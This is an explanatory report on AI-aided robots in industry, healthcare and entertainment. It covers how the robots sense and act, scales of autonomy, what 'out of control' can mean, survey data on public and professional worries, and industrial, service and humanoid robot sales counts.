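# AI-aided robots in industry, healthcare and entertainment: how autonomous they are and whether their deployment is under control

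## What an AI-aided robot is and what "out of control" can mean

An AI-aided robot is a machine that moves in the physical world and uses machine learning or automated planning for at least part of its perception, decisions or movement. These robots pick goods in warehouses, carry supplies through hospitals and perform on stage. Many other robots do not use AI. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), a Google DeepMind announcement of new models, describes most robots as pre-programmed or teleoperated (moved by a person from a distance in real time). The formal definition of a robot does not require AI either. The draft robotics vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) defines a robot as a programmed, powered mechanism with "a degree of autonomy" that travels, handles objects or positions them, and the published standard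 (ISO, 2021) has the same wording.

People who say that robots are getting out of control can therefore have different machines in mind, and different problems, such as an arm that swings unexpectedly or a market that has grown too fast for regulators to keep up. Telling these apart takes some knowledge of how a robot works.

### Sensing, deciding and moving

Every robot repeats a loop in which sensors take measurements, a computer works out the next movement, and motors carry it out. Beer, Fisk and Rogers, in *Toward a Psychological Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, call these steps sense, plan and act, and break every robot task down into them. The planning step can involve little decision-making. In the simplest case, the computer compares a joint's angle with the angle the program specifies and drives the motor to close the gap.

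Safety depends a good deal on what the robot's sensors measure. Some measure the robot's own state, such as its joint angles and motor speeds. Others, such as cameras and distance sensors, measure its surroundings. Without a fence or a separate safety device, an arm that measures only its own joints will go through its motion even if somebody is in the way.

AI can enter the loop at several places. An image-recognition program can find the parts in a bin and pass their positions to ordinary code, which does the rest. A planner can search for a route across a hall or an arm movement that avoids obstacles, often without machine learning. A language model can turn an order into steps, which Google researchers tried in 2022 with a system called SayCan. In the example from Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, the language model breaks cleaning a spill into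 getting a rag and going to the spill, and other software moves the robot.

A learned policy is a trained program that turns sensor readings into movements, in place of hand-written motion instructions. The kind that now attracts the most attention is the vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot movements. Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots* compares it with a language model, which takes in text and outputs text, whereas a vision-language-action model takes in text, images and the robot's state and outputs actions. Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics*, apply the term only to models that generate the control commands themselves, which excludes systems that only pick from a set of ready-made skills.

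Some humanoids use a vision-language-action model that generates movement commands directly. Others, such as the one in *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), use a general-purpose model that calls skills for navigating, picking things up and opening drawers. The difference matters for control because an engineer can review a list of skills and remove some, whereas a model that generates commands directly can produce movements that nobody listed.

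The model usually outputs commands in short runs, or chunks. At each step it receives an observation o (images, an instruction and often joint positions) and produces a chunk of h commands, (a₁, a₂, …, aₕ), each a list of numbers, for example one per joint. *VoxelSBFL* (2026), a paper on predicting the failures of such models, writes the policy as a probability distribution over chunks given the observation, p(a₁, …, aₕ | o), so the same scene need not lead to exactly the same movement twice. The robot may execute the whole chunk or only its beginning before the model receives a new image. Until then, the model does not take into account somebody who has just stepped closer.

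Developers commonly start with a model pre-trained on images and text, then train it further on demonstrations, many of which people record by teleoperating a robot. Conventional robots keep perception, planning and control in separate components, so after a mishap an engineer can check which one failed. A model that maps images directly to movements has fewer parts that can be checked separately. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's umbrella body, lists such "black box" models among the sector's safety and security concerns.

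### Three machines

A welding arm repeats a task program. A programmer moves the arm through the required positions by hand or with a hand-held control unit, the controller stores them, and a fixed routine calculates how the joints move from one to the next. If a car body arrives two centimetres out of place, the arm welds in the wrong spot. Adding a camera and a trained program that corrects for the offset makes the arm an AI-aided robot in a modest sense.

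A mobile robot that plans its own route uses landmarks to find its position on a map, then computes a path to a destination set by a person or an ordering system. If a trolley blocks the corridor, it computes another path. (A cart that only follows markers on the floor does none of this, and ISO has a separate term for it, "automated guided vehicle".) Nobody can predict exactly where the robot will be at a given time, but it only drives, turns and waits.

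A humanoid run by a vision-language-action model makes movements that no one has specified in advance. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the company's account of its own product, describes three stacked layers. The slow top layer interprets the scene and an instruction such as "Walk to the dishwasher and open it", and passes a goal down. The middle layer turns camera, touch and joint readings into target positions for the whole body 200 times a second. The bottom layer runs 1,000 times a second and handles balance and contact. Figure trained that layer in simulation, on more than 1,000 hours of human motion data, and says it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. A company has less room to flatter its product when describing its design than when describing its performance, and this division of labour is common. Google DeepMind also uses one model to interpret the order and track progress,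 and another to move the robot. In both designs, a person gives the instruction in words but does not specify the grip or the footfall.

### A ladder of autonomy

Autonomy is the share of sensing, choosing and acting that a robot does without a person, for a given task in a given place. The first autonomy scales were for undersea teleoperation, and according to *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020), no scale has been universally adopted. Surgical robots have their own scale, from 0 to 5. A Chinese standard for humanoids, described in China Daily's *First humanoid robot intelligence grading standard released* (2025), grades them on five levels along four dimensions. Beer and colleagues' scale is more general. Each of its ten levels assigns sensing, planning and acting to the person, the robot or both. Six of these levels show how autonomy increases.

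| Level | Sensing | Planning | Acting | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Person | Person | Person | Moves the robot in real time |
| Assisted teleoperation | Both | Person | Both | Steers, while the robot swerves to avoid obstacles |
| Shared control | Both | Both | Robot | Sets new goals or plans when the robot has difficulty |
| Supervised operation | Both | Robot | Robot | Watches continuously and can override |
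| Goal-setting | Robot | Robot, within a goal that a person may give | Robot | Names a destination or a result |
| Unattended work | Robot | Robot | Robot | Nothing while the task runs |

Researchers often place a robot on the ladder by counting interventions, the moments when a person has to correct, restart or take over the robot. One measure records the percentage of time the robot works alone and the percentage a person controls it, which must add up to 100. Beer and colleagues note that the time between interventions also depends on how much the operator trusts the robot and how quickly the operator responds. The same robot therefore looks less autonomous under a nervous supervisor than under a complacent one. Beer and colleagues suggest also measuring what share of the subtasks required for the goal the robot completes.

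Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, object to the idea that human involvement must fall as robot involvement rises. The operator and the drones in a drone swarm are both busy, so they put human involvement and robot involvement on separate axes.

Sources also differ on what counts as full autonomy. If a person tells a robot to fetch food and the robot carries out every step alone, Maure and Bruno (2025), in *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics*, class it as fully autonomous. Beer and colleagues' ladder places it one level lower because a person set the goal. Under both classifications, the robot has not chosen its own goal. *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* distinguishes self-sufficiency, the ability to do a task without help, from self-directedness, the ability to choose one's own goals. The ladder mostly measures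 self-sufficiency, while films about robot uprisings are about self-directedness.

### One robot, two levels

A robot's level of autonomy can only be judged for a particular task and setting. Beer and colleagues give the example of the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that vacuums a flat floor autonomously. If the task includes picking up objects and emptying the dust bin, it is semi-autonomous at best, and it cannot vacuum stairs at all.

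A humanoid robot that balances by itself while a person steers it is autonomous in one task but not in another. Carnegie Mellon University's *System Implementation* describes how a person with a headset moves the robot's upper body while a learned whole-body controller adjusts for the weight of the totes in its hands. A robot of this type belongs at the top of the ladder for staying upright, since the controller reads the tilt and joint angles and corrects the posture without human input. The person still finds the shelf, chooses the tote and guides the hands, so the robot belongs at the bottom for putting a tote on a shelf. ISO calls such a mixture semi-autonomous mode and allows the person's input to override the program in steering, and the program to override the person's input to avoid a collision.

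A robot's autonomy depends as much on the setting as on the task. A controller that keeps a robot upright on a warehouse floor may need a person with a rope to help on a wet ramp. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) describes a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in which assessors separately rate the robot's independence from humans, the complexity of the environment and the complexity of the mission, each from 1 to 10.

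For the same reason, a film of a humanoid robot shows little about how autonomous it is. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) concludes that people apparently steered the Tesla robots that served drinks at a 2024 event. Nobody teleoperated the Unitree robots that danced at a Chinese gala in 2026, but dancing is poor evidence that a robot can pack a box. Researchers who study social robots even have an accepted method, called "Wizard of Oz", in which a hidden person operates the robot. Maure and Bruno therefore record separately who does the sensing and who decides on the actions.

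### Six failures

"Out of control" can mean at least six different failures, and evidence that would confirm one can be useless for confirming another. Surveys measure how many people worry about each failure, but not whether the worry is justified.

A robot can make unintended movements, meaning ones nobody commanded or expected, even without AI. For a factory arm, tool speed = J × joint speeds, where J is a matrix called the Jacobian. In certain postures J loses rank, and near those postures some joints may have to turn extremely fast to keep the tool moving evenly. ISO warns that these speeds can surprise an operator. The best places to look for unintended movements are registers of injuries and malfunctions, including the adverse event reports that regulators collect when a medical device malfunctions or is linked to an injury or death. Calculating a rate from these registers also requires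 the number of robots or hours in use. A single video proves that an event can happen but seldom shows what caused it.

A failure to stop is different because the original movement may have been normal. The stop command does not work, comes too late or itself creates a danger, as when a humanoid on stage loses power to its legs and falls towards the front row. Measurements are more informative than records here, because engineers can trigger the safety function, the separately engineered part of the control system that stops or slows the robot, and time the robot's response under load and at full speed.

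Outside takeover means an unauthorised person gains control, such as an intruder driving a hospital's delivery robot into a ward. The International Federation of Robotics cites experts who see a rise in hacking attempts against robot controllers and cloud platforms. Those attempts may not have succeeded, and a security researcher's demonstration shows only that a takeover is possible. Confirmed intrusions would be much stronger evidence, but a lack of public reports would be only slightly reassuring, since victims have reasons to keep quiet.

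AI matters most directly when a robot makes an unsafe choice, meaning that it works as built but picks a harmful action or accepts a harmful instruction. For example, a care robot might bring a patient the pills he asks for, even though they belong to the man in the next bed. Because nothing has broken, a register of malfunctions may miss the case. Laboratory experiments can test for unsafe choices by giving robots dangerous instructions and recording what they do. One of Google DeepMind's benchmarks, which Parada describes, measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe actions and asks for human help when it is uncertain. Such tests show how a robot tends to respond to dangerous instructions, but they don't measure how often working robots receive them.

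Supervision in name only is harder to see from outside. A person is formally in charge but lacks the time, information or attention to step in, like a warehouse employee with twenty robots on one screen. Beer and colleagues explain that an operator who is "out of the loop" when a system fails may be unable to diagnose the problem and intervene in time. Observers of real deployments can detect this by noting how many robots each person watches and how long a rescue takes, which an organisation chart does not show. Intervention counts alone are ambiguous because a low number can mean a capable robot or an inattentive supervisor.

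The last failure, unmanaged spread, occurs when organisations deploy robots faster than rules, records and trained staff can follow, as when a theme park puts humanoids among its visitors before anyone has told the staff what to do if one falls. Sales figures are only partial evidence of this. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) uses ISO's definition of an industrial robot, which requires automatic control and reprogrammability but not AI, so a record number of installations does not necessarily mean a record level of autonomy. The counts also need to be compared with the state of the rules. China Daily (2026) reported that China's industry ministry counted more than 140 humanoid makers and over 330 models in January 2026, a month before a technical committee unveiled the country's first standard framework for such robots. This order of events supports the fear of unmanaged spread.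 Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) describes a platform that can give each humanoid a traceable identity from manufacture to recycling. The platform would weaken the fear, provided that makers and owners actually enter their robots and that faults and accidents are recorded there too.

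## Surveys: who worries about robots, and about what

Many surveys about robots also cover job loss and AI in general, so only some of the answers concern control. One of the largest, Eurobarometer's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025), is based on interviews with 26,415 people in all 27 EU countries between 25 April and 22 May 2024. When asked how they perceived "the use of robots and Artificial Intelligence in the workplace", 62% answered positively and 32% negatively. The positive share ranged from 86% in Denmark to 48% in Greece and Portugal.

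Two-thirds of respondents (66%) agreed that robots and AI would eliminate more jobs than they create, so at least 28% must have both approved of them and expected a net loss of jobs. The share who expected a net loss was eight points higher in 2017, but Eurobarometer changed the question between the two surveys, which may explain part of the drop.

A survey by Hexagon, a company that sells measurement and autonomous systems, is more relevant to control. Hexagon surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries in October and November 2025. *Robot anxiety is highest where robots are least visible* (2026) reports that 52% of British adults chose "I feel worried (something might go wrong)" to describe their feelings about robots, compared with 45% in the United States, 44% in China, 35% in Japan and 29% in South Korea. If each country supplied about 1,000 adults, the margin of error is roughly 1.96 ×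 √(p(1 − p)/n), or three percentage points. The gap between Britain and South Korea is too wide to be chance, but the differences among the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, all at 44% or 45%, are too small to rank them. The formula also assumes a random sample, which Hexagon does not claim to have.

People's comfort with robots depends on where the robots work. Hexagon's *People want robots in warehouses and factories not hospitals or schools* (2026), a second release from the same survey, reports that 63% of adults were comfortable with robots helping in factories and warehouses and 45% with robots in hospitals and clinics. Only 12% would choose a robot over a human to care for the sick, the elderly or children.

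### Patients and passers-by

Elhadi, Abdullahi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 508 adults in the United Arab Emirates between July and November 2025 for *Public Perceptions and Determinants of Preference for Robotic-Assisted Surgery*. They recruited respondents in hospitals, in shopping malls and online, so the sample does not represent the country. About 35% considered robotic surgery safe, 22% unsafe, and 43% were unsure. In these operations a surgeon sits at a console and moves the robot's arms, but only 38% picked that description from a list of five answers.

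In one American study, patients' willingness to have robot-assisted surgery depended on what the robot would do. For *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, Wu, Varnado and colleagues (2026) interviewed 50 people between April and July 2025 who had recently had surgery at one Tennessee medical centre. They asked about robots that would carry out some steps without the surgeon's direct control. More than half of the patients (56%) were "quite a bit" or "extremely" willing to have such an operation. Fewer than half were that willing if the robot controlled the instruments, and only 14% (seven people) were if it made decisions that could leave them disabled. The percentages are rough because the sample was small, but the steep drop is more informative because the same people answered each question.

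Surveys about public places are scarcer. *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* (2026), which covers 345 people in Germany and Japan, reports that earlier research concentrated on people who use a robot and neglected those who pass one. *Public Acceptance of Cybernetic Avatars in the service sector* (2025) reports whether Dubai residents agreed with using robot avatars, which stand in for a person, in 20 settings. About 69% agreed with using them in museums, 58% in parks and streets, and 39% in schools. Healthcare settings came last, and they also came nearly last in Hexagon's survey.

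Few respondents in such surveys have watched an autonomous robot at work. *Public Evaluation on Potential Social Impacts of Fully Autonomous Cybernetic Avatars* (2025) describes an exception, a public event where 333 visitors took part in a demonstration of robots doing physical tasks without human supervision. Their main doubt was whether the robots could finish the task reliably. People who volunteer for a robot demonstration are probably keener on robots than most, but it is still informative that they doubted the robots' competence more than they feared a rebellion.

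### People who work beside robots

The large surveys of workers provide little information about people who work beside robots. Eurobarometer found that 66% of people in work viewed robots and AI in the workplace positively, compared with 57% of people not in work. It did not ask who works beside a robot, so its results don't separate welders in robot cells from bank clerks. The European Commission's *Survey results show that one in three EU workers use AI tools* (2025) covers software and staff monitoring.

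*First Responders' Perceptions of Semantic Information for Situational Awareness* (2025) used a questionnaire that separates personal unease about robots from worries about their effect on society. Most of the emergency workers who answered had positive attitudes on both. The one respondent whose personal feelings were more negative than positive flew drones in the field.

*Clinical employment and nursing students' attitudes towards a humanoid social robot*, a study from September 2026, found that students who already worked in nursing were more favourable to a care robot than students who did not. However, working in nursing does not necessarily give students experience with robots. Neither group's attitudes are a good guide to those of warehouse staff, who may share an aisle with moving machines for a whole shift.

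### Surgeons and nurses

More nurses welcome robots than object to them. *Opinions and attitudes toward artificial intelligence among operating room nurses* pools surveys in which 68% of nurses would like to work with robot nurses and 17% would rather not encounter them. About 53% thought robotic technology could make care safer, while 22% did not. Only 28% expected robots with AI to replace nurses.

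Interviews show the conditions attached to this goodwill. One hospital nurse in *Inpatient Nurses’ Anticipatory Perspectives on Assistive Robots*, a study from August 2026, pointed out that robots can malfunction and that "we as humans should know how to override it and take over". Others warned against relying on the robot too much. Some also feared losing their role. The intensive-care nurses in *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement* accepted help with technical and routine tasks but wanted physical contact with patients to remain a nurse's job.

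There is little evidence on surgeons' views. *Technology-assisted visceral surgery* reports a questionnaire completed by 24 surgeons, who mostly thought that AI could become significant in abdominal surgery within five years but that autonomous surgical robots were unlikely to. These forecasts don't measure worry, since a surgeon can expect such robots to come late and still worry about them. *Surgeon Attitudes Toward AI-Enhanced Robotic Surgery* (2025) reports interviews with 25 Iranian surgeons about autonomy, legal liability and the erosion of skills. Erosion of skills directly affects control, because a surgeon who seldom operates by hand may be unable to take over when the robot fails.

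### Fears about control and other fears

Pollsters do not use the six failures as categories, and their questions fit them only loosely.

| Failure | Closest survey answers | Why the fit is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended movement | 71% of Elhadi and colleagues' respondents fear a malfunction during surgery; 41% of Hexagon's fear malfunction or physical harm at work | A robot that simply switches off has also malfunctioned |
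| Failure to stop | One of Wu and colleagues' patients fears a glitch that the surgeon cannot correct in time | A single interview gives no percentage |
| Outside takeover | 51% of Hexagon's respondents fear hacking or misuse | The answer also covers stolen data and misuse by authorised people |
| Unsafe choice | 14% of Wu and colleagues' patients would readily let a robot make decisions that could disable them | Refusing to hand over a decision is not the same as expecting a bad one |
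| Supervision in name only | 47% of Elhadi and colleagues' respondents fear less use of human surgical skill | They may want a skilled surgeon, whatever the quality of supervision |
| Unmanaged spread | 84% of Europeans in the Eurobarometer survey think robots and AI need careful management; 86% of Hexagon's respondents consider clear rules essential | People can want rules without believing that rules are missing |

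Hexagon concludes that security is the public's biggest concern, ahead of job loss and of machines "going rogue". But the company combined hacking and misuse in one answer, and malfunction might have come first if they had been separate. Respondents could evidently choose several answers, since the top three shares add up to more than 100%.

In Hexagon's survey, 41% of respondents worried about job loss. This differs from the fear that a robot will go wrong, because a robot can take somebody's job while working exactly as intended. One fear can also be more common than the other. In China, 44% of Hexagon's respondents worried that something might go wrong with robots, while fewer than 10% of respondents in a University College London survey worried that AI would reduce job openings, according to the South China Morning Post's *Less than 10% of Chinese public worried about AI destroying jobs*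 (2026). In the United States, the advisory firm Breakwater Strategy and the pollster YouGov found that people expect robots to start taking jobs within five years, but not their own, as Semafor reported in July 2026.

Loss of human contact is a third kind of fear, and it explains much of the resistance to robots in care. Even a perfect emergency stop would not address this fear. *Postoje Čechů k robotům souvisejí s tím, jak důvěřují druhým* (Czech Academy of Sciences, 2026) describes a survey of nearly 1,000 people in which Czechs were fairly open to robots that monitor health or dispense medicine, but many strongly opposed robots that bathe or dress people.

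### How wording moves the answers

Most people do not think first of robots when asked about AI. For *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults in February 2026 which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI, and 29% named chatbots while only 8% named robots or science fiction. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* reports growing concern about AI in daily life, but this does not show that fear of robots is growing.

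The term "robot" is hardly clearer. Eurobarometer's definition covers machines that do tasks humans normally do, and one of its two examples is a supermarket's automatic till. Hexagon defined a robot as a machine that carries out tasks alone or with human guidance. Even so, 56% of its British respondents and 76% of its Chinese respondents considered AI chatbots to be robots. Some people who fear a "hacked robot" may therefore be thinking of leaked chatbot conversations.

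Attitudes to surgical robots also vary with the surgeon's role. *Factors Shaping Public Perceptions of a Range of Robotic Technologies in Surgery* (Shen, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2020 survey in which 1,221 Americans recruited online rated three kinds of surgical robot, each with a written definition. Respondents were less favourable to a robot that operates without direct interaction with the surgeon than to one the surgeon controls or one that gives the surgeon guidance. Because the same people rated all three, differences between samples cannot explain the result. However, the data were more than four years old at publication, and answers to the questions on physical safety were not very consistent with one another. Their Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely answers to questions about the same attitude move together, was 0.22, and the researchers count anything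 below 0.5 as low.

Surveys define "semi-autonomous" differently. Shen and colleagues used it for a robot that advises and never acts without the surgeon's input, whereas Wu and colleagues used it for one that may act without the surgeon's direct control. Wu and colleagues also avoided the term "AI" in their questions. Pew used the term in a December 2022 survey of 11,004 US adults, and 59% said they would not want AI-driven robots used in their own surgery, as Becker's ASC Review reported in *59% of Americans don’t want AI robots used during surgery*. The wording may account for some of the difference between Wu and colleagues' results and Pew's, but so may Wu and colleagues' sample, since all their patients had been through surgery and few of the people invited took part.

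The answers a survey offers can affect which fear ranks first. Malfunction ranked first in the Emirates, where it was an option. In *Medical students’ perceptions and curriculum preferences for robotic surgery in Oman*, the leading disadvantage was cost, at 82%, but malfunction was not an option. The other choices were longer operations, difficulty and no real difference from ordinary surgery.

Blay Whitby, a technology ethicist whom Hexagon quotes, describes a similar effect in care. He observes that most people refuse to be cared for by a robot but accept technology that helps them stay independent at home, even though the technology is the same.

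### What the worry is worth

Survey answers reflect how likely people think an accident is, how bad they think it would be and whether they would have any say in it. More people in Hexagon's survey feared hacking than malfunction, but that does not mean hacking is more common. A video of a falling humanoid can also quickly raise worry, even if humanoids fall no more often than before.

Hexagon argues that worry falls as people see more robots. Britain fits this pattern, with the most worry and the least exposure. Only 30% of its adults had seen or used a robot in real life. China and South Korea fit less well. Exposure was 75% in China and, according to Compare the Cloud's *Robot Anxiety Highest Where Robots Are Least Visible*, 73% in South Korea, but worry was 15 points higher in China. Exposure may still reduce worry in individuals, but people who like robots are also more likely to seek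 them out. If familiarity does reduce worry, it could do so by correcting mistaken fears or by making people complacent.

There are good reasons to discount some of the worry. In Elhadi and colleagues' survey, 360 of the 508 respondents feared a malfunction and 313 did not correctly identify who moves the arms, so at least 165 of those who feared a malfunction did not understand how the machine is operated. Shen and colleagues cite a 2016 survey in which 21% of 747 respondents believed that surgeon-controlled robots acted autonomously. The Czech researchers found that people who distrust others also tend to reject robots, so some of the worry about robots may reflect a general wariness.

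Other worries are about real problems. Maya Cakmak, a robotics researcher quoted by PC Gamer, studied attitudes to humanoids in the home and told participants to assume the robots were safe. The participants still imagined humanoids tripping, tipping over or running out of battery. These are physical hazards of a machine that has to balance, and engineers can test for each of them. The nurses' demand to know how to override a robot is just as practical, and a hospital can check whether its staff know how.

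People also deserve to be heard, whatever the accident rate. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of US adults, 53% thought they had little or no say over the use of AI in their healthcare, and 63% wanted more say. Patients in Wu and colleagues' study wanted to know beforehand what the robot would do and to be able to refuse. Mistaken worry can also do harm, since 31% of Elhadi and colleagues' respondents would decline robotic surgery even if it were the only treatment available.

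## Sales and installation counts: how many robots there are and where

The most widely used robot counts come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), which published its figures for 2025 in September 2026. Market-research firms, manufacturers and a Chinese register also count humanoids, and the totals for the same year differ by a factor of nearly three.

### Industrial robots

Factories worldwide had about 5 million industrial robots in operation at the end of 2025, according to the IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. That is 9% more than a year earlier and more than double the number seven years before. A 9% rise from the previous total of 4,664,000, given in the IFR's *World Robotics 2025 report* (2025), is about 420,000 robots, which brings the total to about 5.08 million. Factories installed just over 600,000 robots in 2025, so the IFR's estimate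 implies that roughly 180,000 older ones went out of use.

China installed 354,000 of the new robots, or 59%, up from 54% a year earlier. The United States came second with almost 38,500, followed by Japan with about 36,200, South Korea with 30,000 and Germany with fewer than 25,000. Installations grew by 20% in China and 12% in the United States but fell by 19% in Japan. They also fell by 11% in the European Union, according to Popa's *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (2026). Three industries accounted for 72% of China's new robots, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026): electronics (96,400), cars (78,900), and metal and machinery (78,700).

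The sales figures are close to complete because the IFR collects data from nearly all suppliers of industrial robots, directly or through national associations. The number in operation is less certain because suppliers may not know how many of the robots they delivered still run.

### Service and medical robots

Professional service robots are machines that trained staff use for work such as delivery, cleaning and guiding visitors. Suppliers sold almost 250,000 of them in 2025, 24% more than in 2024, according to the IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Nearly half (117,500) move goods. Suppliers also sold 8,400 surgical robots, an increase of 57%, and almost 34.2 million consumer robots, most of them for household tasks.

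These figures come from a sample of 238 suppliers, and the IFR does not scale them up to the whole industry. The sample is far from complete. For the previous edition, *World Robotics 2025*, Müller, Jurkat and colleagues (2025) had data on 294 of the 944 producers they knew of, and 51 of those 294 had not sold anything yet. They supplemented the suppliers' answers with annual reports and other public information, and they advise readers to treat the totals as a minimum.

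The IFR strongly discourages comparing figures from different editions because the sample changes each year. If a company that sells 5,000 robots a year answers one survey and skips the next, the total falls by 5,000 even though the market has not changed. Müller and colleagues avoided this problem for 2023 and 2024 by asking each supplier for both years' sales in the same survey. Comparing editions sometimes distorts the result only slightly. The previous edition's total for 2024 was roughly 199,000, which would make the growth in 2025 about 25%, close to the official 24%. In a small category such as surgical robots, one missing supplier could distort the result much more.

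The categories also make it hard to count robots in hospitals and entertainment. Müller and colleagues put robots that carry supplies through a hospital's public areas in the same class as robots that carry plates in a restaurant, and they have no class for robots that perform on stage. Adding the industrial and service totals would count a wheeled robot with an arm twice, because the arm is counted as an industrial robot and the platform as a service robot.

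### No count of AI or autonomy

None of the IFR's figures shows whether a robot uses AI or how autonomous it is. The IFR sorts industrial robots by country, industry and application, and service robots by application and by how they move, such as on wheels or on legs. A welding arm counts as one robot whether it repeats a fixed program or runs a learned policy.

A machine must have some autonomy to be counted, but how much it has beyond that minimum makes no difference. Müller and colleagues require an inspection machine, for example, to have at least a basic autonomous function such as navigation, which rules out machines that a person steers remotely. They call the term "autonomous robot" redundant because a robot is autonomous by definition.

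The IFR drops this requirement for several classes of robot. Its figures for surgery, rehabilitation and firefighting include devices with little or no autonomy. In some cases this is because the law prohibits autonomy, and the IFR gives surgical robots as an example. The 57% rise in surgical robots could therefore consist entirely of machines that a surgeon controls from a console.

### Why the humanoid totals disagree

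The IFR counted about 7,000 full-size humanoids sold in 2025, equal to about 1.2% of the 600,000 industrial robots installed. Some of these humanoids work outside factories, so their share of new factory robots is smaller.

Other totals for 2025 are much higher. The market-research firm Omdia expected about 13,000 shipments, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026). The Chinese broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported that IDC, another market-research firm, counted around 18,000. A Chinese industry alliance counted about 20,000 from Chinese companies alone, according to CNMRA.

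Much of the disagreement comes from definitions. The IFR counts only humanoids taller than 140 cm that are meant for commercial and professional work, and it leaves out those for research and entertainment. The G1, made by the Chinese company Unitree, is about 127 cm tall, according to *Unitree G1 — самый продаваемый человекоподобный роботом в мире (по версии самой Unitree)* (2026), so it is too short to be counted. Unitree's founder calls it the world's best-selling humanoid and says the company has made between 10,000 and 20,000 since May 2024. Of the roughly 5,200 humanoids that Unitree's main rival, AgiBot, shipped in 2025, IDC classed only 1,300 as full-size.

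AgiBot and Unitree also disagree about which robots count as humanoids. Some of the humanoids AgiBot sells have wheels, and Unitree argues that these should not count, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026).

Figures vary even for a single company. Omdia put Unitree's 2025 shipments at 4,200 robots, while Unitree announced more than 5,500. Unitree made more than 6,500 robots that year, according to 24 Chasa's *Акциите на китайския производител на роботи Unitree поскъпнаха с над 16%* (2026), so about 1,000 of them had not reached a customer by the end of the year.

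The IFR's figure is surprisingly high given how much it excludes. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) attributes more than 85% of humanoids in 2025 to performances, education, data collection and guided tours, which leaves fewer than 2,700 of IDC's 18,000 for all other work. The IFR probably counts tour guides as professional robots, which would explain part of the difference. It may also count some robots that gather training data. *Seven thousand humanoid robots sold worldwide in 2025* (Kitson, 2026) reports that many humanoids sold that year were not yet doing productive work, and that companies and research institutes had bought some to collect data for AI models.

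### China's identity register

The Chinese platform that gives humanoids a traceable identity had issued codes to more than 28,000 of them by 9 June 2026, as Zhou (2026) reported in *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理*. This figure counts individual robots, not yearly sales. A standards committee under the industry ministry set up the platform. Each 29-character code has two characters for the country, four for the maker, six for the model and 17 for the individual robot, according to Biometric Update's *China creates digital ID for humanoid robots*.

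This number is four times the IFR's, but the IFR counts one year's sales of a narrow group of humanoids, while the register is cumulative and is not limited to robots sold for professional work.

The register was probably incomplete in June. It covered just over 100 companies and 200 models, while the ministry's January count included more than 140 makers and 330 models. Some of the missing models may have been prototypes that were not for sale. But makers also report more robots than the register contained. AgiBot had made 20,000 by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), and El Diario Web reported in August that Unitree claimed 18,000 two-legged robots. These figures add up to about 38,000, though some of these robots were made after June.

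A complete register would also help investigators explain accidents. Zhou quotes the committee's chairman, Xie Shaofeng, who argues that without reliable data it is hard to tell whether a user's mistake or a defect in the robot caused an accident. The accompanying standard requires an entry for every humanoid sold or used in China. After replacing a key part, a repair company must link the code to the robot again and retest the robot. If these rules work, investigators could trace a faulty part to other robots of the same model, and researchers would know how many robots there are, which they need to calculate accident rates.

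The register may also be the first count to include a measure of AI. El Español's *China cambia las normas* (2026) reports that the code records a robot's level of AI capability. But the four parts of the code that Biometric Update lists fill all 29 characters, so any such level must be stored in the platform's files instead. Zhou's totals for companies, models and robots are not broken down by AI level.

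### Who buys humanoids

Entertainment is the largest use of humanoid robots. The market-research firm Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier (*Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026*, 2026). El Diario Web gives Counterpoint's exact shares by use, and Counterpoint's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives the shares of revenue for 2025.

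| Use | Share of shipments, first half of 2026 | Approximate number of robots | Share of revenue, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment and performance | 33.6% | 7,400 | 26% |
| Data production and research | 27% | 5,900 | 22% |
| Service and guidance | 19% | 4,200 | 15% |
| Manufacturing | 12.8% | 2,800 | 17% |
| Warehousing and logistics | 4.9% | 1,100 | 6% |

Makers shipped about as many humanoids for entertainment in six months as the IFR counted for all professional uses in the whole of 2025. Entertainment and guidance together accounted for more than half of shipments, and these robots often work among visitors who have had no training with them. Manufacturing has a larger share of revenue than of shipments, perhaps because factory humanoids cost more, but the two columns cover different periods.

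TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) reports that "industrial and commercial applications" took more than 70% of 19,100 humanoids in the same six months. If "commercial" includes paid performances and guiding visitors, this agrees with Counterpoint's shares, which also add up to about 70%. The TechNode figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that most humanoids now work in factories.

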